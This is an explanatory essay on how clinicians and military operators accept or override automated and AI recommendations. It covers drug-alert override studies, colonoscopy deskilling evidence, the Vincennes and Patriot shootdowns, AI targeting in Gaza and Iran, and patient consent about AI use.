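Hospital software logs its alerts and how clinicians respond to them. Unlike simulator studies, these logs cover real patients over months or years. But because researchers didn't plant the errors, someone has to work out afterwards which alerts were wrong.

A full record includes the alert, the clinician's response, her stated reason, and what later happened to the patient. For the man bleeding into his hip, it might read "probable sepsis", "overridden", "will monitor" and "discharged alive on day nine". An override rate uses only the first two, so it would be the same whether the doctor had seen the blood in the drain or had dismissed the alert to get back to her order form.

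A patient's outcome is limited evidence of whether the doctor decided well, because patients can survive bad decisions or die after good ones, and the record never shows what would have happened after the other choice. The doctor's response can also change how accurate the alert looks. If the doctor accepts it and gives antibiotics, the man may be counted in the hospital's statistics as a case of sepsis treated in time, whether or not he had it.

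### Medication alerts

Most override studies are about older software that applies fixed rules to drug orders and warns of allergies, interactions or wrong doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 of these studies. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Where reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, checked the overrides against patients' charts and clinical guidelines, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

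For one group of intensive care units, Poly and colleagues list both figures by type of alert:

| Alert about | Share overridden | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Drug interactions | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Drug allergies | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Clinicians overrode the kidney and dose alerts almost equally often, but reviewers agreed with twice as large a share of the kidney overrides. A lower override rate also doesn't mean better judgment. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of kidney alerts, well below the intensive care figure, but reviewers found 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate.

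Inappropriate overrides seem to matter for patients. Five of the 23 studies looked for injuries from the drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries.

The reviewers judged overrides partly by the reasons clinicians gave. "Will monitor" was among the most common, and the studies could count it as appropriate if guidelines supported monitoring, but it is also easy to pick from a menu. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a program that recommended blood-pressure treatment for people with kidney disease. Users overrode 742 of its 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those overrides, or nearly nine in ten, they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A careful user should respond this way, provided they then make the checks.

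Most of these studies examined only the alerts that clinicians overrode, so they can't show how often clinicians follow bad ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* sampled both alerts that physicians overrode and alerts they didn't. Reviewers found 28 of the 382 alerts clinically relevant. Physicians did not override 182 alerts, and at least 154 of those were irrelevant, even if the group included all 28 relevant ones. The researchers deliberately picked drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so alerts in general are probably relevant more often.

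Override rates also depend heavily on how hard the alert is to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system in which mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital could therefore lower its override rate by turning reminders into mandatory alerts, without improving anyone's judgment.

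Hospital records sometimes contain clues about what the clinician knew. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the drugs' breakdown. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts. Based on the study's counts, they overrode 60% when the patient had a previous record of such a drug and only about 4% otherwise. They were probably reasoning that the patient had taken it before without trouble. That history is relevant, but a week on a painkiller without problems is weak evidence about the risk of taking it for a year.

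### AI predictions that doctors could dispute

Deciding who was right is harder with AI systems, because many of them predict a risk instead of applying a rule. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) studied a program that estimates which hospital patients are likely to die. Its alerts prompt hospitalists, the doctors who look after inpatients, to discuss what treatment the patient would want. The hospitalists could click to agree or disagree.

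Clinicians responded to 1,830 alerts between December 2020 and December 2024 and disagreed with 15.7% of them. They disagreed more often when patients were younger, were less severely ill or had certain diagnoses, including COVID-19.

Saleska and colleagues then compared two ways of narrowing the list of high-risk patients. One kept only patients whose alerts the hospitalist agreed with. The other ignored the hospitalist and raised the program's score cut-off from 25% to 50%. Both did little better than chance at separating patients who died within 30 days from those who didn't, scoring about 0.55 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. For a yes-or-no judgment, a score of 0.56 means that the share of alerts hospitalists disagreed with was only about 12 percentage points higher for survivors than for patients who died.

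The hospitalists' judgment identified more of the patients who died, but the higher cut-off was more accurate overall. For a program meant to start conversations, missing a dying patient is arguably a worse mistake than flagging one who survives, which favors the hospitalists. The test was also hard because the program had already flagged every patient in it, which left out the easy cases. A patient's survival doesn't prove the alert wrong, because if a score of 30% accurately reflects the risk of death, seven in ten patients with that score will live.

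Patients whose hospitalist agreed with the alert were much more likely to have a documented conversation, a referral to palliative care, or a change in their resuscitation instructions. But a doctor who was already planning the conversation would naturally click "agree", so this link doesn't show that getting doctors to agree with alerts would produce more conversations. The link also makes it harder to judge who was right, because a patient who decides against resuscitation is more likely to die within 30 days, and that death then counts in favor of the doctor who agreed.

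*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians. Three-quarters said they would trust AI for a stable patient, but only 44% would for a critically ill one. The hospitalists, by contrast, disputed alerts more often when patients were less ill. These findings can both be true, because a prediction of death looks least plausible for someone who seems fairly well.

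### Agreement with a heart-scan program

*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a trial in which an AI program and cardiologists both read ultrasound scans of hearts under stress to look for coronary artery disease. The program and the cardiologists agreed on 512 of the 854 patients and disagreed on 113. The program rejected another 222 scans because of poor image quality, whereas the cardiologists found only ten of the 854 inconclusive.

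The cardiologists and the program agreed on 82% of the scans that both could read. Most of these patients had no sign of disease on either reading, so even random diagnoses made at the same rates would have agreed about 74% of the time. When a cardiologist saw signs of disease and the program gave a rating, the program rated the patient low-risk in 77 of 115 cases.

These counts don't show who was right, especially since the program estimated the chance of a severely narrowed artery while the cardiologists looked for heart muscle that moved abnormally under stress. Disagreement was more common for patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known artery disease. In a separate survey, 61 cardiologists mostly attributed disagreements to the program lacking information about the patient's history and other illnesses. That is plausible, but such patients may be harder for both the program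 and cardiologists to assess.

The surveyed cardiologists said they would need to be 65% to 69% confident in their own diagnosis before disregarding the AI. Those who trusted AI tools more said they would need to be more confident. Most said that if they disagreed with a program, they would order another test, look at the data again or ask a colleague, all of which take time.

### Pressure to comply

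Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* tells the story of Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway, but he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

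Hart had noticed the alert, doubted it and checked it against the patient's condition, but he lacked rank. His refusal led to a better treatment because someone with more authority happened to overhear it. The hospital wouldn't discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. That statement describes a formal override, but Hart had difficulty making his override effective.

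Such accounts may not be representative, because a nurse who wrongly refused a sepsis protocol is much less likely to tell a journalist about it than one who refused correctly.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. If a ward received 12 alerts in a shift and each took ten minutes to check, the six false ones would take up an hour of nursing time. Nurses would have to take that hour from other patients, including some already known to be at high risk, and understaffing makes the loss to those patients worse.

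Hospitals have reasons for insisting on a response. Sepsis is a major cause of death, and early treatment matters. The prescription system's reminders stopped 1% of orders, which suggests that alerts have little effect when people can ignore them. Researchers also need data from the responses to find out whether the alerts are any good. Mitchell's employer, Kaiser Permanente, told Scientific American that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

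Monitoring a tool's performance can lead a hospital to drop it. UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor that tracked vital signs on a cancer ward. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, found its alerts vague and often pointless. After about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt the sensor because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors. Beebe says nurses were catching problems in the sickest patients faster than the sensor did.

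Requiring clinicians to respond to an AI recommendation is more of a problem if only one answer needs explaining. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026), an opinion article that draws on earlier research, describes hospitals that track override rates and clinicians who feel a greater need to justify ignoring the AI than following it. Modi argues that when responsibility for a decision is unclear, following the recommendation can seem safer, whatever the clinician thinks of the program.

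Fear of liability also pushes doctors toward following alerts. Suppose a doctor rejects a sepsis alert and the patient dies of sepsis. The log then contains a correct warning, the time she saw it, and her dismissal. If she instead follows a wrong alert and the patient bleeds to death, the log shows that she followed protocol. Her family doctor friends might consider the second mistake worse medicine, but it is easier to defend.

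A written reason can also protect her. "Drain full of blood, surgeon called" is a much better defense than "will monitor", and the hospital can learn from it what the program missed. The burden comes from requiring a reason for every trivial override, which teaches people to pick whatever answer clears the screen.

Fatigue may reduce the value of alerts even when people welcome them. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analyzed 1,700 bowel examinations in Montreal. With AI assistance, doctors found precancerous growths in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day.

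### Colonoscopists before and after AI

Researchers can't detect deskilling from alert logs, because a lost skill shows only when the system is off. They can look for it in colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, which can turn into cancer, while an AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

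*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

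| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a change in attention more than a loss of ability. A change in attention also seems more likely because the doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and the fall came after three months.

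The last column makes this explanation less certain. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, they should have found at least as many adenomas with AI as they used to find without it. They found slightly fewer, though that difference could be chance. Perhaps their attention slipped on all days and the AI made up for part of it, or perhaps something else had changed at the centers.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. With more patients, the doctors may have worked faster, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The new patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The two centers with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect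 if their early rates were partly luck. Advanced adenomas are arguably the ones that matter most, and the number found per examination didn't change.

The Polish study therefore supports the claim that unaided detection fell after AI was introduced, but it is much weaker evidence that AI caused the fall. The search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

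Two other studies found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
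|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different things. The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret, because they had gained well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could hide some deskilling.

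Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any effect might be temporary. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese center where only half the examination rooms had AI, so doctors there also worked with and without it during the same period. Their unaided detection did not decline over three years, though growing experience could again have masked a loss.

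Trainees may be at greater risk because they might never acquire the skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial warning that trainees could rely on AI in a way that hides their weaknesses until it is removed. The little evidence so far suggests otherwise. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI had better quality measures in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

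The editorial accompanied *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), which had the control group that the Polish study lacked. Some American veterans' hospitals were randomly selected to receive AI devices. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the devices and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% where they didn't, so a general change in patients or workload probably doesn't explain the rise. The study didn't measure how much detection falls when doctors lose AI. To measure that, the hospitals could switch the devices off on randomly chosen days and compare those doctors' results with results from the hospitals that never had them.

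## What military accidents and wartime use show

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its computers were tracking correctly. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft that their computers had misclassified as missiles. Both systems' software was much simpler than today's AI, but investigators reconstructed who knew what and when in far more detail than has been made public about any recent AI targeting system.

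### The Vincennes

The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew, detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away.

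The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and Aegis recorded only a code of the type that civilian aircraft use. But one operator was also sending queries from a separate device, which he left aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The device picked up a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he announced an F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor check the flight schedule, but he found no matching flight. The room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone, and the airliner was late.

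The second mistake concerned altitude. Flight 655 climbed steadily to about 13,000 feet, but shortly before the captain fired, an operator began calling out that it was descending, even though his own console showed it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, and later said he had no reason to doubt the people making them. The large screen the captain was watching couldn't show altitude, and another operator had labelled the aircraft "F-14" on it.

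One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain of the Vincennes raised his hand to acknowledge him. Crew members on the USS Sides, a nearby warship, thought it was a civilian flight. But the airliner didn't answer repeated radio warnings, and the captain took its silence as a sign of hostility. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with take-off to monitor the emergency channel.

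About seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, while also dealing with gunboats and a jammed gun. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 nautical miles away. The missiles killed all 290 people on board.

The F-14 label came from a machine reading that an operator attached to the wrong aircraft, and nobody weighed the Aegis data and rejected it, so this was not a simple case of algorithm aversion. Fogarty suggested that the operator who reported a descent might have confused range with altitude. Navy medical specialists thought that stress might have led the operator to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

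Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the error was decisive, because an attacker could also have used a civilian code, flown in an air corridor and been high above the ship. Crowe was right that a correct altitude wouldn't have proved the aircraft harmless. But a report that it was climbing would have been a reason to hesitate, and the adviser could have confirmed the climb with a glance.

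### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system. Its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode the operator is on the loop, which means the system fires unless someone stops it.

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the aircraft's descent matched the Patriot computer's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that such a missile was coming straight at them. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

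The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the airmen didn't know about. The battery could have used a second type of code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew also lacked a full picture of nearby air traffic. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. In either case, the crew had little time to call another unit.

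John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, describes the second accident in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the order let the system fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

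The officer had authority over the launchers but either didn't know or had forgotten what his order would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered that unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the officer had done what the Army trained him to do.

Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that this information never reached operator training. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and the Army's inquiry criticised their training as "rote drills". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

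The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriot's automation was poorly suited to this war. The system had been designed for heavy missile attacks, but it met nine enemy missiles among about 41,000 friendly sorties. If its software mistook only one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would raise about ten false alarms, slightly more than the nine real ones. A crew trained to trust every alarm would be wrong about more than half of them, even though the software classified nearly all friendly aircraft correctly.

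### What the inquiries recommended

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system showed** | A climbing aircraft with a civilian-type code | An incoming anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile that didn't exist |
| **What people did** | Reported a descending F-14 | Believed the display | Made the launchers ready without intending to fire |
| **Who could prevent or stop the shot** | The captain | The battery crew | The battery crews and the officer at battalion headquarters |
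| **Information that might have helped** | Altitude on the large screen | Other units' view of air traffic | A reminder that "ready" meant "fire" |

Telling crews to trust the computer more would have helped on the Vincennes but done harm at the Patriot batteries. The inquiries recommended changes to what crews saw and practised. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screen and making the identification device follow the aircraft an operator had selected. Crowe wanted crucial data separated from the rest. Fogarty also proposed exercises in which some target drones imitate airliners near simulated attackers, so that crews would have to tell them apart.

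After the Patriot accidents, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley quotes the board as recommending confusing training scenarios that include "unbriefed surprises". This resembles the varied, unpredictable practice that helped airline pilots in the simulator.

The Army changed some of its training, and crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But similar errors were still frequent in a later operational test, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that they still happened when tests departed from the script. Training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. He also complained that nobody had clearly defined the "positive human control" that such systems were supposed to have. In his experience, officials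 could consider the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the controls. Directive 3000.09 also does not clearly define "appropriate" judgment.

The Air Force took a blunter approach during the war, barring Patriot crews after the second shootdown from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot accidents in that campaign, but the crews also faced no more ballistic missiles. If one had come, they might not have had time to request permission.

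Training was also a problem in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed rapid missteps, rushed training and failed equipment. The US Navy added in its summary that the ship and the rest of the group had too few chances to train together, and that the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", meaning crew members who speak up firmly when they think something is wrong. On the Vincennes, an officer did speak up to suggest that the aircraft was commercial, but he was easy to miss in a noisy room.

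### Why accidents can't give an error rate

These investigations show how an override can fail, but not how often it does. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units in 2003, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. Those two shootdowns amount to about 0.005% of the 41,000 friendly sorties. Neither percentage measures how often crews caught the system's mistakes. The same two aircraft would have been lost if Patriot had produced 20 false tracks and crews had rejected 18 (90%), or if it had produced only two and crews had rejected neither.

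Boards of inquiry rarely examine cases in which a crew correctly held fire. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, but anecdotes can't establish how often crews correctly held fire. Whether a mistaken strike is investigated also depends on who was hit. A navy knows when one of its own jets is missing and can trace the missile that hit it. If the targeting officer approves the strike on the building full of families, her headquarters may record a destroyed command post and have no reason to look again.

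Secrecy and mistaken memories further distort the record. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified. The findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to come out, according to a 2004 *Washington Post* story reprinted by the AI Incident Database. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, had been flying at more than 500 miles an hour, and had been outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three.

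The ship's data tapes made that correction possible. One crew member remembered seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet, well below its true altitude. Fogarty's team checked the recording and found that this was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the wreckage fell. Without the tapes, several sincere witnesses would have supported the false account. Investigators of an AI-assisted strike would need a similar record of what the program recommended, which data it used, what the reviewer opened and when she approved.

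### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known claims about AI in the Gaza war come from anonymous testimony. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. A related system, Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures as targets. The officers said that early in the war reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew that roughly one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong.

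A check like that could catch cases where the system had mistaken a woman for a male militant. It couldn't distinguish a militant from a male relative using the militant's phone, or from a policeman whose communications resembled a militant's. If the testimony is accurate, the reviewers had the formal power to override the system, but it was effective against only a narrow class of errors.

The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. According to later accounts that defend the procedure, a reviewer's brief check did not lead straight to a strike. In these accounts, the software is used only to gather intelligence at an early stage. Other staff then corroborate the information, legal advisers review the proposed attack,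 and only a commander can order it. Commanders are supposed to look at the underlying sensor data, the times of images and the intercepted communications, which would include the date of a week-old phone intercept.

Both accounts could be partly true. Twenty seconds might have covered one stage of a longer process, or officers might have shortened the process for low-ranking targets in the first weeks. A written procedure shows what officers were supposed to do, while testimony from six people can show that some ignored it but not how many. To settle the matter, an independent investigator would need the review times for a random sample of nominations, including rejected ones, and evidence of who was hit.

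Shereshevsky warns that legal writers often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence. His experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found the opposite, algorithm aversion. But the participants weren't working through a long queue in the weeks after a massacre, so the experiment doesn't rebut testimony about what officers did under those conditions.

### Maven and the war with Iran

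The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the American military, combines imagery and other intelligence on a map and helps staff identify and process targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024, before the war with Iran, that one American targeting officer could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The figures don't measure the accuracy of his decisions or the pace of approvals in any later war.

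In a May 2026 essay, Shereshevsky cites reports that AI decision-support systems played a central role in American and Israeli operations against Iran. The essay doesn't single out Maven, give a speed for approving targets or attribute a particular mistaken strike to AI. The systems could have played a central role whether people reviewed every nominated target carefully or did almost no review.

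A strike on the wrong building would not necessarily be the AI's fault, even if Maven had processed the target. The program might have misread an image, but it might also have accurately displayed an old entry from a human-made target list, or recommended the right building before someone entered the wrong coordinates. Better image recognition might prevent the first error, and a prominent date beside each entry might help people catch the second, but neither would stop someone from mistyping coordinates.

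### Options the commander never sees

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that an AI system can also determine a decision by leaving options out. He imagines a commander whose aircraft are running low on fuel when an AI highlights one building. The system has already dropped other possible targets and other explanations of the data, so the commander can only approve or refuse what is left.

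Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives but give them too little weight. A veto on each recommendation doesn't solve the problem. The targeting officer could correctly reject the building with washing on its roof and still never learn that the enemy staff had moved to a farmhouse, because the program ranked the farmhouse too low to show her. She would have avoided a commission error but made an omission error.

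In a training exercise Talbert took part in, an AI monitoring a hotel's cameras lost track of a man who left by a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping his head down. The system had ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst found the man only by rewinding the footage and recognising his uneven walk. This is a single anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible. An enemy who learned what the system ignored could exploit it.

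The UK Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture. Its radio equipment was missing, so some of the evidence against firing never reached the crew, much as if a filter had removed it. Talbert, who uses Patriot as a contrast, is therefore only partly right that the crews could see the relevant alternatives and weighed them badly.

A defender of these systems can reply that someone always has to filter, because no commander can examine every building in a city. Before AI, junior analysts decided which reports a commander saw, and they too overlooked things and had favourite theories. A program might even flag a target that tired analysts would have missed, and Talbert agrees that AI can improve judgment by reducing complexity. This is a good reply to anyone who wants an unfiltered display, but it doesn't show that a particular program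 filters well. A program used by every headquarters could also omit the same kind of target for all of them.

Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. He also suggests that one person should find a target and another authorise the attack, and that the system should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it, and the person authorising a strike would write one sentence explaining why the target qualifies now. That sentence could become as empty as "will monitor" on a drug alert. Only the first proposal deals directly with hidden options. Analysts could also regularly examine a random sample of what the program discarded, which is the only way to learn how often it drops something important.

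Talbert accepts that some of these safeguards would be impractical in missile defence, where people may have only seconds to act. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, also thinks high automation is necessary against a missile attack large enough to overwhelm human operators. These reasons seldom apply to a planned strike on a building.

### More strikes, each of them lawful

The other argument applies even if every recommendation is correct and every strike lawful. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany point out that the law of war prohibits some attacks and permits others but doesn't require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often left such targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and process them all. If AI finds lawful targets much faster, that last limit largely disappears, and armies can cause more destruction without breaking the law.

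Suppose a strike on a certain kind of command post is expected to kill two civilians, and a lawyer correctly judges that this isn't excessive relative to the military advantage. A force that finds 100 such posts might kill 200 civilians, and one that finds 2,000 might kill 4,000. The officer who reviews the last proposed strike faces the same question as the officer who reviewed the first and can give the same correct answer, but neither is asked whether there should be 2,000 strikes.

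Shany and Shereshevsky consider tightening the rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. For strikes that use AI decision support, the law could presume a strike illegal above a fixed number of civilian casualties, or permit civilian harm only when the target is high-value. A limit of two casualties per strike would change nothing in the example. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would reduce the number of strikes, but lawyers would have to agree on what counts as high value. Shereshevsky also acknowledges that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

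Defenders of AI targeting point out that it might distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones better than overworked people can. If so, it could spare civilians whom a cruder process would have killed, and this benefit could outweigh the harm from additional strikes if the old process was bad enough. But the argument about restraint would still apply even if the AI never misidentified anyone.

The other main reply is that the machines aren't the cause of the scale of destruction. A government determined to bomb widely might do so with human analysts and poorer intelligence, and a longer target list leads to more strikes only if there are enough aircraft and munitions. Shereshevsky treats this as an open question and describes the argument about restraint as theoretical. To test it, researchers would need to compare similar campaigns with and without these systems, which is difficult because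 wars differ so much and armies keep the relevant records secret.

Commanders can start reviewing a campaign's total strikes and expected civilian deaths, as well as each target, without waiting for that research. Before a campaign, they could set a number of either at which someone senior must decide whether to continue. A targeting officer who reviews one building at a time can't make that decision, however long she has for each.

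## What patients are told about AI and how they respond

A doctor normally needs a patient's consent before treating him, whereas a commander does not seek consent from the civilians a strike might harm. Consent is informed only if the patient knows the facts that matter to his choice, which lawyers call material facts. Doctors, ethicists and legislators disagree about whether the use of AI is a material fact.

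### When AI use matters to a choice

Many American courts ask what a reasonable patient would want to know before accepting care. Michelle Mello and her colleagues apply this test to AI in a JAMA article, which Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) summarizes. Doctors don't usually mention the software that reads heart tracings or the rules that score a patient's risk, although both affect treatment. Mello and her colleagues see reason to treat AI differently because many patients would change how they think about their care if they knew AI had guided it. In the surveys they cite, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified.

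A fact can make people uneasy without changing what they choose. Suppose the doctor tells the man with the new hip that a program has flagged sepsis, and that she has examined him and agrees. He would probably take the antibiotics. If she told him that nobody had examined him since the alert, he might ask her to examine his hip first. The missing examination matters more to his decision than the use of AI, and a notice that mentioned only the AI wouldn't tell him about it.

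Courts have had few chances to decide whether doctors must tell patients when they use AI. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), says current doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases, with exceptions such as when a patient asks directly. She favors "proportionate transparency".

### Whether to tell every patient

One argument for telling every patient when AI is used is that a hospital can't know in advance which patients would care. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, add that clinicians already have more power than patients and shouldn't increase the imbalance by hiding relevant facts about care. Patients also seem to assume that a person wrote the messages they receive, so saying nothing leaves some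 of them with a false belief.

Patients can sometimes catch an AI program's mistakes. If the program's note of a consultation says that a man has stopped taking his blood thinner when he said he had started it, he is the person best placed to notice. He may read the note more carefully if he knows that a program wrote it.

Mello and colleagues think that disclosing every tool is impractical and not always in patients' interests. They warn that it could overwhelm patients and erode trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. Under their framework, disclosure depends on how much harm a tool could do and whether the patient could act on the information. A program that sorts refill requests would rank low on both, but one that helps a surgeon choose between two operations could do serious harm, and the patient could ask for another opinion. Kusterbeck quotes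 a researcher who similarly wants patients more involved when the AI is riskier but warns that a lengthy consent process can confuse them and interfere with good care.

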